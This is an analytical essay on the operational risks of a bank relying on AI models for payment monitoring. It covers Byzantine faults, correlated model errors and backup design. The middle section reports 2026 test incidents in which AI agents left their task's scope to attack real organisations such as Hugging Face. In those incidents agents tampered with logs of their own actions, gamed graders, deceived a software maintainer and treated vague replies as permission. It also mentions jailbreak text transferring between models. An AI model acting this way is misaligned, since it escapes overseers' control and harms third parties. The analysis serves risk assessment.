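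The £20m is a worst case for this example, not a forecast. There are few estimates of how much timing helps an attacker in practice. The security company Veracode quotes figures from an early version of the payment-network study by Eisenbach and colleagues, in which an attack on a large bank on its worst date did 25% more damage than an attack by someone who didn't know that date. This is far less than a factor of 20, but the 25% measures the extra loss once an attack has succeeded, whereas the factor of 20 applies to *c*, the chance that the controls fail in the first place. An attacker with good enough information might raise both.

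### Byzantine faults, or how many copies can go wrong

A bank might try to protect itself by having several models check one another. Computer scientists have long studied how many faulty members such a group can tolerate. The hardest case is a *Byzantine fault*, in which a component may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different members. The name comes from a story in the 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease.

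Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors. The commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and the loyal generals need a procedure that guarantees that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and, if the commander is loyal, that they obey the order he sent.

Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack if the commander is loyal, so he must always follow the order he received. The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2, so a treacherous commander can send one of them to attack and the other to retreat.

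A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they get the same three reports and make the same decision. In general, tolerating *f* faults takes 3*f* + 1 participants, or four for one fault and seven for two.

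This limit applies when messages are unsigned. If the generals can sign their orders with signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can detect a commander who sends contradictory orders, because each order carries his signature. They can then agree no matter how many traitors there are.

The guarantee depends on how many participants are faulty, regardless of how many separate causes the faults have. Suppose the bank has seven automated checkers that exchange unsigned verdicts on each high-value payment. The group can tolerate any two failing in any way. But if three run on the same model, a single flaw in that model can produce three faults, which is more than the guarantee covers. The other four might still outvote them, but the bank can no longer count on it. Adding more copies of the same model would not help, since each new copy could fail with the rest. Signatures don't solve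 this either, because a correctly signed verdict can still be wrong.

Lamport and colleagues also show that the same control can need different designs for different causes of failure. Fairly simple arithmetic is enough to stop a broken machine from accidentally producing another machine's signature, but designers need cryptography if a "malicious intelligence" is guiding the machine. They conclude that protection against arbitrary faults inherently takes substantial resources, and that designers can reduce them only by assuming that some kinds of failure won't happen. One common assumption is that a computer may stop answering but will never answer wrongly, which would rule out every silent failure in the bank's monitoring.

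*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that gives a task to several AI agents and takes a majority vote. It assumes that agents may be wrong but not adversarial, which cuts the number needed to tolerate *f* faulty agents from 3*f* + 1 to 2*f* + 1, or from seven to five when two are faulty. This is a reasonable saving if the errors are independent, but if three of the five agents made the same mistake, they would still win the vote. The bank might also find the assumption hard to check. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) assumes that an agent cannot tell whether another agent's wrong answer is an honest error or deliberate.

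Tests with AI agents have given mixed results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents tried to agree on a number in which none had any stake, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven agents solved school-level maths problems and in most arrangements kept their consensus with as many as six malicious members, well beyond the classical limit. The results probably differ because an agent can solve a maths problem itself and ignore the malicious members, whereas an arbitrary number has no right answer. A suspicious payment falls between the two cases, because it either is or isn't criminal but the checkers may lack the information to find out.

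### Four assumptions and the replies to them

In its strongest form, the directed-failure objection needs four things to be true:

1. *A conflicting aim.* The model, or someone steering it, wants a result that the organisation does not want.
2. *Knowledge of weak moments.* The model or the attacker can tell when the controls are weak.
3. *Access.* The model can take actions that would bring the result about.
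4. *Consistency.* Copies of the model behave alike, so that they act together and do not give one another away.

Supporters of the supplier argument have a reply to each.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, and that research could settle the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their essay, argues that research cannot settle it so easily, because the danger depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI. This objection is fair for society as a whole but weaker for a single model in a bank, because researchers might one day discover that model's aims, if it has any, by studying it. For now, neither side can cite a reliable rate for this kind of failure. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that a lack of historical data makes it hard to estimate the risk that people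 lose control of an AI system.

However, the directed-failure objection can hold even without misaligned models, because a criminal who gains influence over the bank's model supplies an aim that conflicts with the bank's.

**Knowledge of weak moments.** The bank can keep its rosters away from the model, vary them unpredictably and test the fallback without notice. It can also make cover more even, so that there are fewer weak moments to learn about. These measures help, but a model might still infer something from the date or from how quickly analysts return their decisions. Secrecy also isn't always the best policy. In the example of the two attack plans, Brown and Cox find the defender safest when the attacker can research both plans thoroughly, because 28% of the time the attacker learns that neither would work and doesn't attack. A bank with strong cover every day might therefore benefit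 from making that known.

Supporters have their best reply on access, because a firm can restrict what a model has access to without knowing anything about its aims. A model that cannot create payments cannot send money to a criminal, even if it tries to. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that people already give AI systems access to important decisions, citing their wide use in the American armed forces. In UK finance, though, most agents still only make recommendations.

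But a model needs some access to be useful. The bank's model clears 19,000 alerts a day without review, and that access alone would be enough for a gang that wanted its transfers to go through. Restricting access prevents harm outside the model's job, but not the harm it could do by performing the job badly. To reduce that harm, the bank would have to let the model clear fewer alerts on its own and pay for more analysts.

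Copies of a model would have to behave consistently to fail together, but they often receive different inputs and instructions, and the same model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. If each copy had to judge for itself when the controls were weak, some would probably act too early and alert everyone else. However, identical copies might respond alike to an obvious cue, such as a public holiday, which would take little judgement. An organisation can make this less likely by using different models for different checks, but only if the models have different weaknesses. Dung and Mai similarly argue that the value of several layers of protection in AI safety depends on how far their failures are correlated. Consistency matters most for harm across a whole market, since one copy in the right place could be enough to harm a single bank.

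The four assumptions are not independent, so the chance that all of them hold can't be found by multiplying their probabilities, which would give about 6% for four even chances. An attacker who has taken control of the bank's model already has an aim, has probably studied the bank's weak moments, and can give every copy the same instruction. Access may then be the only one of the four that the bank can still deny the attacker.

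### Planning without a base rate

More generally, security specialists already prepare for attacks without knowing how likely they are. In cybersecurity threat modelling, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, analysts take the attacker's point of view and identify what is worth attacking, where trusted and untrusted parts of the system meet, and which routes an attacker could plausibly use. Eisenbach and colleagues call their study of the payment network a "pre-mortem" because it begins by assuming that an attack has succeeded. Neither method requires knowing how often such attacks have happened in the past.

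Financial regulators also count deliberate attacks as operational risk. CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016), from two international committees that set standards for payment systems and securities markets, tells the organisations it covers to manage cyber risk as part of operational risk. It also gives two reasons why their traditional frameworks may not work well. First, a motivated attacker persists, so an organisation may find it hard to detect an attack, remove the attacker completely or tell how far the damage extends. Second, a supplier of a minor service may be as dangerous as a supplier of a critical one, because either can give an attacker a way in. This is a problem for Shelby's matrix, which prescribes only ordinary monitoring and change control for a model that is unimportant and easy to replace.

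The World Bank adds that some cyber attacks can make business-continuity arrangements ineffective. For instance, a bank that automatically copies its records to a second site will copy corrupted records as well. Restarting quickly can also be a problem. CPMI-IOSCO expects critical operations to resume within two hours, even in extreme but plausible scenarios, but warns organisations to use judgement in case restarting makes matters worse, which would be much less of a concern after a power cut.

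The regulators' position therefore supports treating deliberate harm as operational risk, but it undermines the claim that causes don't matter. A bank that wants to apply the same thinking to an embedded model, such as its monitoring model, has to consider the model as both a possible target of an attack and a possible source of one. Ziosi and colleagues point out that "threat modelling" in cybersecurity means identifying threats to a system, while in work on advanced AI it sometimes means identifying threats from the system.

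The bank might start by assuming that its model is already helping a gang on a day when only 40 analysts are at work, then estimate how much money the gang could move before anyone noticed. If that is more than the bank could tolerate losing, it can limit how much money leaves on the model's approval alone, without first estimating how likely this scenario is.

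## Whether AI models have failed in coordinated or deliberate ways

The directed-failure objection rests mostly on reasoning and hypothetical examples, but since July 2026 there have been real incidents to compare it with. Agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. All these agents were taking part in tests rather than working for customers, and they ran without some of the safeguards that customers normally get.

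### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. They estimate about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other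 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, though OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

Many of the agents had tasks with no permitted solution. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the grader to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face with the narrow aim of finding data that would show how the grader worked. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the attack did not improve their scores, because the grader did not check how answers were obtained.

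Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach. Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's timeline, writes that the agents entered its main systems on 11 July and that it cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police and, on 16 July, told the public, still without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

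OpenAI could have known earlier, because in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but by 8 July agents in the next round of tests had built a new one.

This was clearly a coordinated failure, because the copies communicated and divided up the work. It also resembled an adversarial failure in one way, because the agents got around a control that had stopped earlier agents. No human attacker was directing them.

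Some of the copies refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. OpenAI's discovery began with an alert about unusual use of credentials, not with the refusals.

Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' reasoning before they act. They found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway to help their "peers". At least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so successfully in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. However, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they acknowledge that it made errors and could have misled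 them. Earlier accounts had made the agents sound more innocent. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

### Three breached organisations and a rejected contribution

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside contractor left them connected, and they attacked real systems. In the worst case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that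 ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That view seems fair where a model was acting on false information, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. The newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic finds this encouraging, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

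The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same week. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on hacking exercises. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, starting on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

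In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer spotted it and refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. One agent also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so there was some coordination, though far less than at Hugging Face.

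AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Simon Willison, a software developer, called the result "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. These conditions explain much of the misbehaviour but perhaps not all of it, since AISI reports that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

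It is hard to derive a failure rate from these results. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten to about one in 12, but Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. The rate also varies a lot between models in the same tests. At AISI, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Neither organisation was trying to estimate how often a customer's model would misbehave, and the bank in the running example could not use either figure as its own.

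### The Australian Medicare portal

In the incident closest to ordinary use, OpenAI asked an agent in June to research medical spending in Australia. The agent was running in an internal test without the usual safeguards, but nobody had asked it to hack anything, even a fictional target. When a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, denied it access to some information, the agent broke in and viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

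The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent broke in on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

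Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the break-in either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

### How long people took to find out

| Incident | First intrusion or action | When the testers found out | When those affected found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 13 July, on their own |
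| Anthropic's three organisations | April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic reached |
| AISI's test runs | 25 July | 28 July | The maintainer rejected the code when it arrived; AISI contacted others later |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |

OpenAI took 83 days to notify Services Australia, 29 of them after it had recorded the incident. It told the Australian government that it had spent those weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

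If the bank's supplier had a similar delay and took 29 days to report a fault it had discovered, the model would clear another 551,000 alerts without review in the meantime (29 × 19,000). The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which was contacting a stranger, whereas a bank can put a notification deadline in its contract. But the deadline would only cover the time after the supplier discovers the fault, and in the Medicare case that discovery took OpenAI up to 54 days.

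### Simulations and the developers' own ratings

In September AISI published results from a simulation of the July behaviour that put no live systems at risk. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the filters that block hacking. Even when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack.

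The model often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The comparison between models also needs care, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. A weaker model might try and fail, and the 6.3% figure excludes failed attempts. However, AISI did find that GPT-6 Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the other two models.

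OpenAI, by contrast, describes GPT-6 Astra as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in the company's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The security company Socket complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement gave these flattering figures but left out the independent findings. Those appear only in the longer system card, the document on a model's abilities and risks that developers publish at its release.

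Both sets of results could be right. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI recreated a situation in which earlier models had misbehaved. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. On most days, sorting a bank's alerts is probably more like the coding tasks. But the directed-failure objection is about unusual days, and average behavior on ordinary work is little guide to those.

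Anthropic's September 2026 system card rates the risk from misalignment as "low". The companies that issue such ratings sell the models they rate, although OpenAI acted against its commercial interest when it shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico attributes that decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models.

By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. That model and GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended imitation of a company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had told the models to break in, so the test measured skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automated protection but no human defenders.

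The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with continuity-planning advice, such as being able to isolate and restore compromised systems while critical services keep running. It acknowledged that none of this was new, in comments quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* also mentions an "AI-powered hack" that disabled some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. It does not identify who or what was behind the hack, so criminals may simply have used a new tool.

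### Test accidents or a warning

A supporter of the supplier argument could accept all of this and still not be very worried. The incidents happened in tests, most of which asked the agents to hack something. Hugging Face and AISI responded in the usual way, by cutting off access and stopping the runs. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. A bank that buys a model with those safeguards on should therefore face a much smaller risk.

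That is a good argument about likelihood, but the estimates come from the developers themselves. OpenAI had also improved its monitor using what it learned from the investigation, and the monitor would not have that advantage against a new kind of failure. Incident response was also not the only reason the attack on Hugging Face ended. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity on 12 July to many agents' runs having ended by then and to the agents having found little of use in the attack.

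The incidents also suggest that copies of a model can coordinate without anyone setting them up to do so. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training that taught agents to work together, so it could appear in other models trained the same way. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". The AISI and Medicare cases have since made a pattern more plausible, at least in testing.

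The attack on Hugging Face supports consistency more than the other three assumptions behind the directed-failure objection, since so many copies joined in. There is much less evidence of a lasting aim that conflicts with the user's. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. But some of those agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the group. This is probably the closest any of the incidents came to the influence-seeking Christiano described. The METR and Redwood investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

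None of these incidents involved an embedded model, with its normal safeguards on, working against the organisation that used it. Nor do they show a model waiting for controls to weaken, as it would have to do to time a failure for the bank's most vulnerable days. At Hugging Face, the agents attacked soon after they found a way in.

The absence of such a case is only mildly reassuring, because several of the victims did not know they had been broken into. Anthropic and OpenAI found those break-ins by searching their own test records, and they started looking only after Hugging Face caught an intruder.

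## Whether a backup model fails independently

A bank that worries about its main model can pay for a second one from another supplier. The second model can serve as a *standby*, which takes over the alerts when the main model stops. This helps if the two suppliers seldom have outages at the same time. The second model can instead serve as a *checker*, which reads the same alerts as the main model, so that a payment goes through only if both models clear it. This helps if the two models seldom make the same mistakes. A pair of models could easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

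### What a bank loses by switching

*Failover* means moving work from a failed system to its backup, which may be worse at the job. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much worse. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, took published results for 288 models on 452 benchmarks, or standard tests, and sorted the tests by the kind of banking work they resemble. For each kind of work, the method compares every pair of models that took the same test and gives the higher scorer a win. It turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, scaled so that the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. A model rated 60 is roughly in the top sixth.

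Hudson would use the next-highest-rated model from a different provider as the fallback, as long as the gap in ratings is acceptable. For illustration, a bank might tolerate a gap of 2 points but not 10. Hudson did not measure what happened in any real failover.

The ratings are only a rough guide for the bank in the running example. They count wins and ignore margins, so nobody can convert a gap in points into a number of missed alerts. Hudson also warns that public tests of money-laundering checks are scarce, so ratings for that kind of work rely heavily on tests of general reasoning. And because a rating shows how often a model is right but not which cases it gets wrong, two models with the same rating could miss the same alerts or completely different ones.

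Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that a firm can keep copies of its prompts and outputs but, as far as he knows, cannot transfer login credentials or a conversation in progress to the second model. This matters little for sorting alerts, since each alert is a new case, but it would matter more for an agent halfway through an investigation.

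### The beta-factor calculation

Engineers who design safety systems for nuclear power stations have long had to deal with common-cause failures, such as a flood that stops two cooling pumps at once. One of their simplest tools, which dates from the 1970s, is the *beta-factor model*. It uses *q* for the chance that one unit fails, and β (beta) for the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other unit:

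**chance that both fail ≈ ((1 − β)q)² + βq**

The first term is the chance that both units fail from separate causes, and the second is the chance that a shared cause makes both fail. The units fail independently when β is 0, and the backup adds no protection when β is 1.

Suppose that 500 of the bank's 20,000 daily alerts concern payments that really are suspicious, and that each model wrongly clears 1% of them. One model on its own would miss five a day. With a second model as a checker, the result depends on β:

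| β | Both models wrong | Suspicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | One every 20 days |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | One every 10 days |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | About one every 2 days |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 2.5 a day |
| 1 | 1% | 5 a day |

A β of 0.1 makes a joint miss about eleven times as likely as it would be if the models failed independently. The checker is still worth having, because it catches nearly 90% of the suspicious payments the first model misses. But a bank that assumed independence would expect to miss about 18 suspicious payments a year and would miss nearly 200.

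Assuming independence understates joint misses by a larger factor as the models improve. If each model missed only 0.1% of suspicious alerts, two independent models would both miss one in a million, but with a β of 0.1 they would both miss about a hundred in a million. Cutting each model's miss rate tenfold would reduce joint misses only about tenfold, because almost all of them would come from shared causes.

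For hardware, safety engineers often use β values between about 1% and 10%, based on long failure records. Banks have no such records for language models, so they have to look at experiments.

### How often separately built systems make the same mistakes

The best-known experiment is older than language models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program alone from the same specification. The programs had to decide whether an imaginary missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random tests.

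Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own failure rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to one another made mistakes in the same places.

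However, the published counts imply that two programs picked at random failed together on only about 13 tests in a million, while the average program failed on about 700. That corresponds to a β of a little under 0.02. The experiment shows that an independently written backup is much better than no backup, though much less effective than it would be if the programs failed independently. It is often wrongly cited as proof that such backups don't work.

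Elliot Kim and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

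Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure. They found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more. Models grading other models' answers also favoured those similar to themselves, which weakens the case for using one model to check another.

The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is different from β. The bank's models can only clear an alert or pass it on, so when both are wrong, they always agree. The bank needs to know how often the second model also clears an alert that the first has wrongly cleared. It could find out by collecting, say, 100 suspicious payments that its main model is known to have missed and showing them to the second model. If the two were independent, the second would miss about one. With a β of 0.1, it would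 miss about 11. Collecting the 100 is the hard part, because a bank often learns of a missed payment only when the police or an auditor finds it.

These studies make Hudson's method less attractive for choosing a checker. Taking the closest-rated model limits the loss of performance at failover, but among the best models it may also pick the one most likely to repeat the main model's mistakes. A standby should probably be as good as possible, while a checker might be more useful if it were slightly worse and more different from the main model. Kim's and Goel's results give the bank a reason to measure how often the two models make the same mistakes on its own alerts, but they can't replace that measurement because they come from test questions and since-overtaken models.

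### The outages of 3 September 2026

The most useful recent evidence on backup models comes from a Thursday morning in September, when three rival AI services had trouble at the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that each service often has outages, but that all three rarely go down together. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

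| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6.23am | 9.16am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, also known as xAI) | About 6.30am | About 10am | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | About 7.43am | 8.17am, with further errors later in the morning | A routing error |

Two of the three failures may have shared a cause. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, which apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether its own failure was connected. Realtid's *Alla tre stora chattbotar låg nere samtidigt*, a Swedish report from the following week, points out that the Memphis failure could explain Grok and Claude but not ChatGPT, because OpenAI's error occurred on different infrastructure. A common cloud supplier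 did not seem to be at fault either. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, told ITPro its services were normal.

OpenAI blamed routing for ChatGPT's trouble. Some people online suggested instead that users who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after Claude's, but nobody has published evidence of an overload.

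If the Memphis explanation is right, a bank with Claude as its main model and Grok as its standby would have had separate contracts with two suppliers that relied, at least in part, on the same data centre. With ChatGPT as the standby, it would have had a working backup for the first 80 minutes. Using models from several suppliers does not necessarily protect a product either. The coding tool Cursor does this, but it also had problems that morning and blamed them on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

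The outages would have done little harm to the bank in the running example. Claude had problems from about 2.20pm to 5.15pm London time, and a full team of analysts could have kept up with the high-value alerts by hand. The supplier argument is strong in this case because the failure was obvious, brief and easy for staff to cover.

One morning is too little data for a good estimate of β, though. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that when several providers fail together and nobody establishes why, their customers cannot judge how likely a repeat is. A bank can at least ask each supplier where its model runs and whose computing capacity it rents.

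### Shared mistakes and shared aims

All of this evidence concerns unintended failures, namely mistakes in the experiments and infrastructure problems in the September outages. It does not show whether two models might work towards the same harmful result.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer ran on two different models, but OpenAI had made both. In the AI Security Institute's test runs, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both took unsanctioned actions, which suggests a similar tendency but not a common plan. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, also gives some reason to prefer a backup with a different origin. They gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model picked up the preference even though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The preference generally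 didn't transfer when the two models had different base models, the versions developers start from before further training.

A backup from a different developer therefore probably protects better against a shared aim than against a shared mistake, though the evidence on aims is thin. The bank should check that the two models come from different developers, because two suppliers can sell products built on the same model.

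But a directed failure can happen even if the two models have different aims. A criminal gang looking for payments that the bank will let through only needs both models to have the same blind spot. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that models from different companies can share blind spots. They developed text that defeated the safeguards of small, freely available models, then tried it on commercial models they had no inside access to. It worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's models and 66% on one of Google's, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's. Developers have since replaced all those models, so the percentages are out of date. But the spread between them still shows that a second model's value against an attacker can depend greatly on which model the bank picks.

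The beta-factor model is a poor guide here because it treats failures as random. Suppose the bank has measured a β of 0.1 on ordinary alerts. That figure reflects the usual mix of payments. A gang that finds one kind of payment both models miss will send only that kind, and for those payments β is effectively 1. A misaligned main model might do something similar if it could predict which payments the checker would clear, even if the checker were honest.

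### Fixed rules as a backup

A supporter of the supplier argument could reply that the bank would get a more independent backup from a set of fixed rules, such as holding any payment over a certain size to a new recipient. Such rules have no training data and don't need a specialised data centre. They will make more mistakes than a language model, but the mistakes should be different.

Aircraft designers pair a complicated, high-performance system with a simpler one that engineers understand thoroughly and that can take over when needed. The computer scientist Lui Sha describes this approach in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His examples include the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

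If the rules fail independently of the main model and miss a share *r* of suspicious alerts, both will miss 1% × *r* of them. By the formula, a second language model with a β of 0.1 brings the joint misses down to 0.11%. The rules match that if they miss about 11% of suspicious alerts, eleven times the second model's own miss rate. If β were 0.5, the rules could miss half and still match the second model.

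The drawback is false alarms. Suppose the rules flag one in ten of the 19,000 alerts that the main model clears each day. The analysts would then have 1,900 alerts to review on top of their usual 1,000. A full team of 60 could just manage that, but it would use up nearly all the spare capacity the bank keeps in case the model fails.

Rules and models can also fail together. They usually use the same payment records, so if a record gives the wrong country for the recipient, both may miss the problem. A model trained on the bank's past decisions may also have learned the old rules' mistakes. And a patient gang can work out a fixed rule by sending small payments and noting which the bank stops. A simple backup looks like the better checker against accidents, but against a gang it helps most when the bank changes the thresholds often and keeps them secret.

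### When every firm switches at once

A standby supplier may not have enough capacity if many customers switch to it at once. Suppose three suppliers serve 40%, 35% and 25% of the market, and the largest stops. The other two must then serve the whole market instead of 60% of it, which requires 67% more capacity. If all the largest supplier's customers had chosen the second-largest as their standby, that supplier would have to more than double its output, from 35% to 75% of the market.

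To cover the loss of any one of the three, the suppliers would together need spare capacity equal to at least half of the market's normal demand. They could hold, for example, 10 points at the largest, 15 at the second and 25 at the smallest, which would then have as much capacity idle as in use. Computing power for AI is expensive, so a supplier has little reason to keep that much idle unless customers pay for it.

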